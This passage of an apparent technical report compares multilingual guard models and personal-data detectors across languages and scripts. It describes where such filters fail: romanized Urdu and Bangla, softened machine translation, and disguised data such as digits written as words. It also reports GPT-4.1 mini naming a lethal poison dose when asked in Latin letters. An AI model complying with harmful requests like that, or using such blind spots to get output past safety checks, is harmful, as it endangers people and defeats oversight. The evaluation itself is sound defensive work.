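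Training it required labels for the point where an answer turns harmful, which ordinary datasets don't have. The Qwen team cut off each harmful answer after every token and had several models complete each fragment. They set the boundary at the first token where the ordinary Qwen3Guard classified at least 85% of the completions as unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe. The second condition matters because a model may continue an innocent opening in a harmful way.

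People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of them. It did worse on answers that included the model's reasoning, where it caught about two-thirds within the first 128 tokens.

The loss in accuracy from streaming depends on the language and the size of the model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to streaming didn't lower its F1 in English, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.68 in Japanese and from 0.75 to 0.70 in Korean. Both languages usually put the verb at the end of the sentence, which might make partial text harder to judge, though the team didn't test this explanation. The 4-billion-parameter model lost about as much in English as in Korean.

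### Adding culture and law

NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 was trained on a smaller dataset than PolyGuard, with 386,661 examples in nine languages. *CultureGuard* (2025), the paper behind it, describes a method for adapting safety examples to each culture, since a literal translation of an American example may not offend speakers of another language. The paper reports a 1.28% improvement over PolyGuard.

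Cultural adaptation for one language doesn't automatically carry over to its neighbours. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google's translation service to extend NVIDIA's data to ten South Asian languages. They translated the culturally specific examples, which deal with religion, caste and social identity, from Hindi into Tamil, Urdu and the other languages. But a remark that offends a Hindi speaker in Delhi may mean something different to an Urdu speaker. Their guard outperformed NVIDIA's, but they built its training and test sets with the same pipeline, which gives it an advantage.

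In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their dataset without translation. They collected 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI for 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately from French. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote requests and answers in that language. Five models checked each example against its rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed.

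The number of rules depends on how much each government has written. The Chinese documents produced 157 rules and the Turkish draft bill produced 10. Many rules concern how companies run AI systems, so an "unsafe" text may be a polite explanation of how to launch a system without the required human oversight, which most guard models have not learned to treat as harmful.

The researchers also trained a guard, BabelGuard, in two sizes. These are the results for answers:

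| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard, 7B | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| BabelGuard, 1.5B | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| PolyGuard | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

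The larger BabelGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can read a policy along with the text, and Zhao and colleagues gave them the relevant rule each time. Having the rule may account for much of their lead, since the small BabelGuard scored about the same as PolyGuard. Even with the rule, the best guard missed half of the unsafe answers. The small Llama Guard flagged safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart, despite a respectable recall.

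Qwen3Guard's recall of 3% was measured on answers that the researchers deliberately wrote close to the legal boundary, and individual human annotators agreed with the dataset's labels only 73% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3Guard misses 97% of all threats, but it does suggest that an operator who needs a filter for local regulations can't rely on a general guard just because it supports the language.

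BabelGuard is still trained partly on translated data. Its training set combines 31,000 BabelSafe examples with 25,000 each from PolyGuard's and NVIDIA's training sets, both of which are largely translated.

### LionGuard 2: a small classifier for Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built a filter specifically for Singapore, where people often write in Singlish, a form of English that mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter, a classifier for Singlish, English, Chinese and Malay, with partial support for Tamil. The government uses it on both prompts and answers.

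LionGuard 2 first uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. LionGuard's own part is a small network that processes this list. It has 850,000 parameters, about one eight-thousandth as many as PolyGuard, and takes up 3.2 megabytes.

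The network gives one overall safe-or-unsafe score and separate scores for six categories of harm. Where a category has two levels, such as discriminatory remarks and outright hate speech, the network estimates

p₁ = P(level 1 or higher) and p₂ = P(level 2), with 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

The constraint prevents the model from scoring a text as probably hate speech but probably not discriminatory. The overall score comes from a separate output and can still conflict with the categories, as it did for about 4% of test examples. None of the six categories covers personal data.

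The training set has only 26,207 texts. Most are comments from Singaporean forums, and the rest are examples from public English datasets and comments rewritten as chatbot requests. To choose automatic labellers, the team compared six language models with six people and kept the three that agreed most with the people. Training takes less than two minutes, and the classifier runs on an ordinary processor.

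Tan and colleagues also tried translating training data, the method PolyGuard depends on. They used GPT-4o mini to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but adding the translations lowered F1, so they removed them. They suspect the translations lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. The final training set contains Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where Singaporeans had mixed them into Singlish, so the classifier otherwise relies on the embedding to handle those languages. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for public English datasets alone and 0.82 for both together.

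The team then compared LionGuard with larger guards and commercial services on RabakBench, a set of Singaporean texts:

| Filter | Singlish | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 or 0.88 | 0.78 or 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.70 | not supported | 0.21 | not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
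| OpenAI Moderation | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The paper gives LionGuard's Malay and Chinese scores as 0.88 and 0.78 in one place and as 0.78 and 0.88 in another. LionGuard scores highest in every language except Tamil, where Model Armor and Llama Guard 4 do better. RabakBench uses LionGuard's categories of harm, which favours LionGuard, and the commercial services may have changed since 2025. Still, the table gives scores by language, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft leave out of their language documentation. Google had not listed Malay or Tamil among its tested languages, yet Model Armor scored higher in both than in Singlish.

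LionGuard can be small because it relies on OpenAI's embedding model to process every text. If OpenAI changes that model, GovTech may have to retrain the classifier. Another embedding model may not be a good substitute. With one from Cohere, the same classifier's F1 in Tamil was 0.04.

### When two teams test the same guard

Results for the same guard can vary a lot between teams. PolyGuard's developers and the Qwen team both measured an F1 of 0.74 for PolyGuard on its translated answers, but Zhao and colleagues got 0.57 on the same benchmark. They also got a lower score for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, 0.71 against the Qwen team's 0.78. A possible reason is that one team showed the guards both the request and the answer, while the other showed only the answer. An answer like "Yes, mix them at that temperature" is hard to judge without the request.

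NVIDIA's small lead over PolyGuard also disappeared when Zhao and colleagues tested both guards on six existing benchmarks. Nemotron Safety Guard v3 had an average F1 of 0.76, and PolyGuard had 0.77. Each guard slightly outperformed the other on answers from its rival's dataset. Differences this small shouldn't decide which guard an operator chooses. BabelGuard came first with 0.82, but its developers ran the test and had trained it on data from both rivals.

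A test on Polish, a language that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both claim to cover, used real traffic instead of a benchmark. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, took 3,000 random prompts that people had sent to Polish chatbots and ran several guards at their default settings. People then checked every flagged prompt against that guard's own definition of harm. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

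| Guard | Prompts flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Wrong flags as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard, 0.1B | 206 | 65 | 141 | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 17.2% |

The researchers built Bielik Guard themselves and trained it on Polish texts that volunteers had labelled. It made as many correct flags as Qwen3Guard, with 496 fewer false alarms. At Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate, a service would wrongly interrupt about one user message in six.

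The researchers didn't check prompts that no guard had flagged, so they couldn't measure recall. They tested the guards on prompts but not answers, and the only Qwen3Guard model they included was the smallest. The test covered only Polish, so it can't show whether the same guards raise fewer false alarms in English.

### Why one threshold behaves differently in each language

A single threshold, often 0.5, can give different false-positive rates because the scores themselves depend on the language. Suppose a guard's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in English and in two other languages, A and B:

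| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless answers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average score, harmful answers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| False-positive rate at 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Recall at 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 84% |
| False-positive rate at 0.6 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Recall at 0.6 | 50% | 84% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.5, languages A and B both have seven times as many false alarms as English. In language A, the guard separates harmful from harmless answers as well as it does in English but scores everything 0.1 higher, so raising the threshold to 0.6 gives exactly the same results as in English. In language B, the scores of harmful and harmless answers overlap more, so the higher threshold reduces false alarms only by missing half of the harmful answers. Language B therefore needs a better guard rather than a different threshold.

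The Qwen team's experiment with different mixes suggests that scores can shift like this if the training examples in one language contain a larger share of harmful text. Translation errors could have the same effect. If mistranslation leaves ordinary Polish sentences labeled as harmful in the training data, the guard's scores for harmless Polish text will rise.

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes act as a coarse threshold, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that switching between them can affect some languages much more than others. On a set of toxic prompts, changing the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.75 in English and from 0.88 to 0.44 in Arabic, evidently because the model had labelled much more of the toxic Arabic text "controversial". On the translated answers, the two modes had almost the same scores in every language, so an operator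 can't assume that a setting chosen on prompts will have the same effect on answers.

F1 alone doesn't show whether a guard model's errors are mostly missed harmful content or harmless content flagged by mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) charts false-positive rates by language as well as F1, but PolyGuard's and Qwen3Guard's developers don't report those rates.

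An operator can set a separate threshold for each language. With 1,000 harmless answers in Polish, for example, a threshold just below the twentieth-highest score would flag 2% of them. The operator then needs harmful Polish answers to find out what the new threshold misses. Recalibrating Bielik Guard's crime category cut wrong flags on the 3,000 prompts from 36 to 19, but it also cut correct flags from 74 to 66. On a separate set of prompts, mostly about crime, recall dropped from 70% to 56%.

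Separate thresholds also make language identification necessary again, because the filter has to match the threshold to the text's language. Setting them requires plenty of harmless text in each language, since a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

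## Urdu in two scripts and in English translation

Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers, is usually written in Nastaliq, a right-to-left style of Arabic script. Many people online instead write Roman Urdu, which uses Latin letters and often mixes in English words. Choosing a detector or a threshold by language overlooks this difference, because it assumes that each language has one written form. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) compared language models' verdicts on Urdu texts with their verdicts on English translations of the same texts. Depending on the model, 16% to 32% of the verdicts changed.

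### How the study counted a miss

The researchers took 4,396 texts from five public datasets. Of these, 2,572 are in Urdu script, 835 in Roman Urdu and 989 in Roman Urdu mixed with English. Five models labelled each text hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the text into English, under instructions not to "soften or sanitise" it, and labelled its own translation.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues counted how often the label changed in translation. They also gave each model a "Missed-in-Urdu" score, the share of all texts that it labelled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

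| Model | Missed-in-Urdu | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.9% | 31.6% |

Misses of this kind made up less than half of the changes. For GPT-4o, the other 15.6% of texts either moved between "hateful" and "offensive" or went from harmful in Urdu to normal in English. The paper gives no rate for texts that became normal in English, the figure that would matter most to an operator who translates first. Its charts show more of these texts for Llama and Qwen than for the larger models.

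The score also doesn't use the datasets' human labels. All five models passed 1,216 texts in the original that people had labelled hateful, far more than the roughly 450 behind Qwen's 9.9%. If a model passes such a text in English too, the score doesn't count it as a miss. But some of the human labels may be wrong. In a pilot, the researchers found a post labelled "hate" that defended a religious minority.

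As a control, the researchers ran 1,000 English posts through the same program, and no labels changed. But these posts needed no translation, so the control doesn't measure how often rewording alone changes a label. Translation quality also matters. On a sample of 125 texts, the three larger models changed 10% to 14% of their labels when using their own translations, 12% to 15% with Google's, and 19% to 25% with translations from Meta's NLLB.

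The models' ranking by miss rate is uncertain because the paper's significance tests are inconsistent with the rates it reports. The tests show no difference between Claude's 3.6% and Llama's 6.5%, but a very large one between Claude's 3.6% and GPT-4o's 2.4%.

### One threat in three forms

An invented threat shows how a message can pass in one form and not in another:

> میں تمہیں نہیں چھوڑوں گا

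In Latin letters this can be written "main tumhein nahin chhorun ga" or "mai tumhe nai choru ga", among many other spellings. Word for word it means "I will not leave you", but said in anger it means "I won't let you get away with this".

The two scripts have no letters in common, so a word list for one can't match text in the other. Roman Urdu also has no standard spelling. Zubair, Saeed and Asif (2026), in *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, name this as one of the main difficulties in detecting hate speech in Roman Urdu. Romanization also loses information because four Urdu letters usually become "z". Translating into English removes the spelling problem, but the translator has to choose a meaning. If it chooses the literal one, an English classifier receives what looks like a promise of loyalty.

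A tester can separate the possible causes by comparing a detector's verdicts on the original, on a machine translation and on a careful translation by a person:

| What went wrong | Original | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector can't read the original | passed | flagged | flagged |
| The machine translation softens the wording | flagged | passed | flagged |
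| The harm depends on local knowledge | passed | passed | passed |
| The machine translation makes harmless text look harmful | passed | flagged | passed |

The Missed-in-Urdu score counts every text that a model passes in Urdu and flags in English, so it combines originals the model couldn't read with false alarms that the translation created. It leaves out softened translations and harm that depends on local knowledge. One message can have several of these problems.

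### When the detector can't read the letters

In the Urdu study, the Roman Urdu and mixed datasets had the fewest changed labels for every model. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin letters bring the text closer to English, but call this tentative because they had only one dataset for each form. The datasets also contain different texts rather than the same texts in different scripts. The mixed dataset was originally collected to study emotions, so it may contain more harmless messages, which would stay "normal" in both versions.

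A test on Bangla, another language that people often write in Latin letters, points the other way. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, put the same 2,049 prompts into Bangla script, Latin letters, and a mixture of Bangla with English, Hindi or Urdu. Three guard models passed these shares of the 1,351 unsafe prompts:

| Guard | Bangla script | Latin letters | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
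| PolyGuard, 7B | 32.7% | 60.4% | 35.2% |
| IndicGuard, 4B | 30.3% | 62.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 57.3% | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Bangla isn't one of PolyGuard's 17 languages, but IndicGuard was trained on it and still missed twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer in Latin letters, but it flagged 19.8% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% in Bangla script. Six general language models also did worse in Latin letters, passing on average 47% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 49% of mixed ones and 63% of those in Latin letters.

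This is stronger evidence about Latin letters than the Urdu result, because the content stays the same and the score measures misses rather than consistency. A model that misses a threat in both Roman Urdu and translation still counts as perfectly consistent. But a program produced the Latin and mixed versions, and nobody checked them. The program made the mixed versions by replacing about 40% of the words without regard to grammar, so they may not resemble what people write.

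Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier. When trained only on Bangla script, it had an F1, averaged over four severity levels, of 0.87 on that script and 0.39 on Latin letters. Training on all three forms raised the score on Latin letters to 0.84. The base model was the same, so a lack of suitable training examples explains most of the gap. People's own spelling would be a harder test, because the same program produced the Latin versions for both training and testing.

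Larger models can often read the Latin form. Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five models to explain 53 Bangla insults. The models explained 89% correctly in Bangla script and 84% in Latin letters, though gpt-oss-120b did better in Latin letters.

### When the translation changes the wording

Machine translators can make a text milder without refusing to translate it. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, observed that Google's Gemma 2 9B tends to replace swear words with softer ones. A vulgar French complaint about being woken up became "a rough awakening" in English.

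Instructions to keep the original tone, like those in the Urdu study, are only a partial solution. When Nishimwe and colleagues told Gemma to preserve profanity, it sometimes invented swear words. With similar instructions, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of the texts in a dataset, compared with at most 3% without them. In the Urdu study, the same model refused only two translations and GPT-4o refused 23, all of which the researchers excluded from their results.

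A translation can be correct and still lose what made the text hateful. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on hateful memes from six languages, using the original captions and Google's translations of them. The models detected hate best with the original captions. Sarcasm in Bengali captions, for example, often became a harmless statement in English. Native speakers rated how well samples of the English translations preserved the meaning, on a scale up to 4. German scored 4.00, Arabic 3.75, Bengali 3.00 and Spanish 2.89.

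Translation made an Arabic meme look like hate speech against women. In the meme, someone complains during a lovers' quarrel, but the English reads "You made me hate girls". The Urdu study would have counted a change like this as harmful content missed in the original.

Translation usually improved detection in *Translate, then Detect*. Wang and colleagues' results may differ because they used general models that could already read the original languages, so there was less to gain from translation. They also translated the captions but not the words inside the images, so the two no longer matched.

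Checks on translators can miss softening, where a translation is less toxic than its source. Alastruey and colleagues measured added toxicity, meaning toxicity that appears only in the translation, in 207 languages. The test sentences were non-toxic, so the test could not detect softening.

Human reviewers who rely on English have a related problem. In an example from *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged a Chinese post hateful. When the model explained its verdict in Chinese, it quoted the slur, and hiding the quoted words changed the verdict. In its English explanation, it left out the slur and cited general hostility, and hiding the words it quoted did not change the verdict. A reviewer who read only the English explanation would have got the wrong reason for the verdict.

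### When the harm depends on local knowledge

Some harmful messages contain no harmful words in any language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of a message telling a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat. The message may be part of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, or about a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. Even a perfect translation can't separate the two, because the difference is who is writing to whom.

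Judging other messages requires knowledge of a community, such as which insults are serious and which are banter. Habib and colleagues asked models and native speakers to rate the offensiveness of 100 Bangla expressions on a five-point scale. The models' average rating was 3.9, compared with 3.0 for the speakers. The models rated some mild slang about the body up to four points too high and some threats two points too low. They apparently reacted more to rude-looking words than to what the expressions meant.

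Urdu test data may contain relatively little indirect hate. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) describes its Urdu dataset as full of explicit slurs and direct attacks, while its Hindi and Bengali datasets contain more sarcasm and culturally specific hate. A filter could score well on explicit Urdu abuse and still miss much of the abuse that is less explicit.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests this more directly with a set of hateful statements that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. It compares them with harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark in order to condemn it. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the statements in eleven languages. Urdu was not included, but Hindi in Latin letters was, and everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar. These are some of the results for two guard models:

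| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

PolyGuard missed almost none of the hateful English statements, but it also flagged three-fifths of the harmless ones. Such a guard would block people who report abuse or argue against it. PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hateful ones there than in any language except Hindi.

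In Hindi, both guards barely distinguished hateful statements from harmless ones. Each had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 in English. Yet each guard also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any of the other ten languages. Testers therefore need the rate of missed hateful statements as well as the rate of false alarms, because false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

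A larger model didn't solve the problem in Arabic or Hindi. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. Native speakers classified the same Arabic and Hindi statements with 86% and 92% accuracy, so the statements were clear enough.

The test is limited because many of its statements come from templates, with only about 20 for the hateful statements in each language. The guards were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. All three researchers are connected to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for recognising harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

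### Why one language label isn't enough

Roman Urdu is hard to label by language even when it contains no English. The Urdu words "main" (I), "to" (so) and "hum" (we) are spelled like English words, and many everyday sentences are the same in Roman Urdu and Roman Hindi. If a pipeline labels a Roman Urdu message as English, it may skip translation, as X-Guard does for English text. If it labels the message as Hindi, it may choose a detector that handles only Devanagari. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a word list with Hindi entries in Devanagari flagged none of the Hindi statements written in Latin letters, whether hateful or harmless.

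Sentences that mix languages are harder still to identify. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, tested a standard identifier on sentences in one or two languages, including Hindi and English in Latin letters. When it gave one label, it was right for 98% of the single-language sentences but could not name both languages of a mixed one. When it gave the two languages it ranked most likely, it named the correct pair for 22% of the mixed sentences but added a wrong language to every single-language sentence.

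Labelling each word separately is unreliable too. The identifier gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words, and it labelled the English words "same" and "lady" as Norwegian. Radoła and colleagues retrained an identifier on single words as well as sentences and combined it with a method that finds the main language, removes the words that fit it, and identifies the language of the rest. The combination identified exactly the right languages for 39% of mixed sentences and 96% of single-language ones. Choosing the labels for all the words together improved the results further.

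A guard model that processes the whole message doesn't need a language label. In the Bangla test, mixing languages raised the three guards' miss rates by only two to three percentage points. Sending a whole mixed-language message to a multilingual guard may therefore be safer than choosing a detector by language, although this is uncertain because the test used artificial mixtures.

### When a model writes the Urdu

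People wrote the texts in the Urdu study, and many of the texts were social media posts. A chatbot may answer a Roman Urdu question in Roman Urdu, but its spelling will probably be more regular than a person's, which would make the answer easier to convert into Urdu script and scan again.

The Bangla test gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Its Latin versions came from prompts in Bangla script, so a perfect conversion back would cut PolyGuard's misses from 60% to 33%. A real converter would help less, because a "z" or "s" can stand for more than one letter.

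The script of a request can also change what a model writes. When Kabir and colleagues put the unsafe prompts to six models, a panel of AI judges rated 78% of responses appropriate in Bangla script and 68% in Latin letters. GPT-4.1 mini complied with 44% of the harmful requests in Bangla script and 53% in Latin letters. It refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when asked in Bangla script, but named a quantity when asked in Latin letters. Command A+ complied less often in Latin letters (18%, compared with 32% in Bangla script), apparently because it understood less. For some models, a filter therefore has more harmful output to catch when requests are in Latin letters, the script that guards handle worst.

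The Missed-in-Urdu rates can't be applied directly to a chatbot, because they are shares of all texts in datasets with a lot of abuse. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, its filter can't miss harmful content in 4% of all answers. The operator has to measure the filter's recall instead, separately for each script. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found no hate-speech dataset that mixes English with Urdu in its own script, so an operator would have to collect answers with that mix and ask Urdu speakers to label them.

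## REDACT: testing personal-data detectors in 25 languages

Companies rarely publish figures that would help the operator of a multilingual chatbot choose a filter for names, addresses and ID numbers. Amazon lists 17 languages for its personal-data filter but gives no scores. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on invented personal data in 25 languages. The best, a general language model, reached an F1 of 0.64, while Microsoft's toolkit Presidio reached 0.20.

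### How personal data varies

In Hungarian the family name comes first, so a person with the invented name Anna Nagy would be "Nagy Anna", and "nagy" is also the ordinary word for "big". Spanish speakers usually have two surnames. Russian names include a patronymic, formed from the father's first name, and their endings change with grammatical case. "To Anna Petrova" is "Анне Петровой", so a filter that searches for "Анна Петрова" misses it.

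American addresses start with the house number, German addresses have it after the street name, and Japanese addresses run from the prefecture down to the building, usually without a street name. A birth year of 1998 is 2541 in the Thai calendar and the tenth year of the Heisei era in the Japanese one, so a pattern that matches only years from 1900 to 2099 misses both.

The format of a national ID number depends on the country rather than the language. An answer in Dutch may contain a Dutch or Belgian number, and one in English may contain an Indian one. An operator can check every answer against every country's ID patterns, but this also flags order numbers and other harmless strings of digits.

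### A checksum that works in any language

Many payment and ID numbers contain check digits, which a program can calculate from the other digits. Card numbers use the Luhn method. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For the invented number 9000 1234 5678 9016, the steps are:

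| Digits | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| After subtracting 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The bottom row adds up to 60, so the number passes. If the last digit were 7, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

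The calculation uses only digits, so it works as well in a Thai answer as in an English one, once the program has removed spaces and converted local digits to 0–9. About one random number in ten also passes the check. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter check. The program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1, which is true of only about one random number in 97.

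A checksum can't help detect "the card ending in 9016" because most of the digits are missing. It can't help detect names either, so a detector still has to learn names separately for each language.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an outside test of OpenAI's small model for finding personal data, scores each type of data separately. On English customer-support messages, the model's F1 was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Data with a regular format wasn't always easier to detect, though. On financial documents, the model did better on names (0.80) than on email addresses (0.66).

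### How 13,427 records cover 25 languages

A language model wrote each REDACT record from a plan, such as one for a hospital chat in Thai with some English mixed in. Each plan sets nine properties: language, subject area, format, length, difficulty, amount of language mixing, density of personal data, distance between items, and which types appear together. Covering every combination would take 10,886,400 records.

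Vats and colleagues instead used a covering array, a sampling plan in which every pair of values occurs at least once. The plan includes a Thai log entry, a Thai text with heavy language mixing, and a log entry with heavy mixing, but it may not include a Thai log entry with heavy mixing. After the researchers removed faulty and near-duplicate records, the remaining 13,427 covered 98.2% of the pairs. These records contain 324,078 items of personal data of 51 types, about 24 items per record.

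The model had to invent numbers that satisfy the real checksums. It also listed each item exactly as it appeared in the text. A program then searched for the item to find its position, so the model didn't have to count characters.

Three further labels record whether the text discloses each item or only mentions it hypothetically, whether the item is complete, partial or obfuscated, and how sensitive it is.

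### Results for the five detectors

The researchers ran the detectors on 1,000 records, 40 in each language. Besides Presidio, they tested GLiNER, which searches for text that fits types described in words, such as "passport number". They also tested Privacy Filter, which sorts what it finds into eight broad types, and matched those to their own 51 types. Finally, they tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two general language models, with instructions but no extra training.

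| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | F1, average over 51 types | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.77 |

A finding counts as correct in the main score if it has the right type and overlaps the item at all. Privacy Filter loses two-thirds of its score when spans must match exactly. F1 doesn't show whether the predicted spans are too long or, worse, too short, so an operator who masks text needs to check this separately.

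The two language models led in all 25 languages, and Presidio came last in all of them. GLiNER and Privacy Filter usually scored close together and changed places in a few languages. Uppala also compared Privacy Filter with Presidio on customer-support messages, using Presidio's own language model for each language:

| Language | Presidio, F1 | Privacy Filter, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.430 | 0.596 |
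| French | 0.414 | 0.620 |
| German | 0.367 | 0.601 |
| Spanish | 0.366 | 0.645 |

Presidio did somewhat worse outside English even with the right model loaded. It would probably score even lower if an operator left it set to English for every answer, as OpenAI Guardrails appears to do.

### Sensitive, partial and disguised data

REDACT's highest sensitivity level largely follows the special categories in EU data protection law. It includes religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, health and criminal offences, plus dates of birth, which the researchers added. Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive, although it has an entity type for nationality, religion and politics. The other four detectors did best on the most sensitive items.

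Privacy Filter has no type for religion or health, so its recall of 0.57 on these items is hard to interpret. Vats and colleagues attribute much of the result to its broad labels for ID and account numbers, but their own rules place such numbers in the middle level, so some items may have the wrong level. The language models' high recall may be partly due to the generated text, where a sensitive fact can appear as plainly as "Religion: Catholic".

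Partial items include "J. Smith" and the last four digits of an ID number. Presidio found 2% of them, GPT-4.1 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%. Obfuscated items are either names distorted by scanning errors or text already masked, such as "[NAME]". These were harder for the language models than partial items, and Presidio found 7% of them. Recall on obfuscated items is a poor measure of leaks, because a filter that misses "[NAME]" leaks nothing.

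De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested several ways of disguising personal data separately. Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal data in examples that used "[dot]" or a similar substitute in an address, and 91% where look-alike symbols replaced some characters. It found only 67% when digits were written as words and 63% when unusual spaces broke up the text. A pipeline could undo some of these disguises before scanning, as it does with Base64, but to turn number words back into digits it would need a list of them for each language.

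Nearby words also affect detection. In English examples, Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "my home landline number", 57% of those that came before the clue, and 32% of those with no clue. A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it may have to judge a number before the clue appears.

### How far to trust REDACT

The forty records for each language contain about 960 items, but the margin of error is wider than 960 separate items would give. If a detector can't handle one record's format, it may miss all 24 items in that record. REDACT is therefore better evidence for the overall ranking than for small differences between, say, Czech and Danish.

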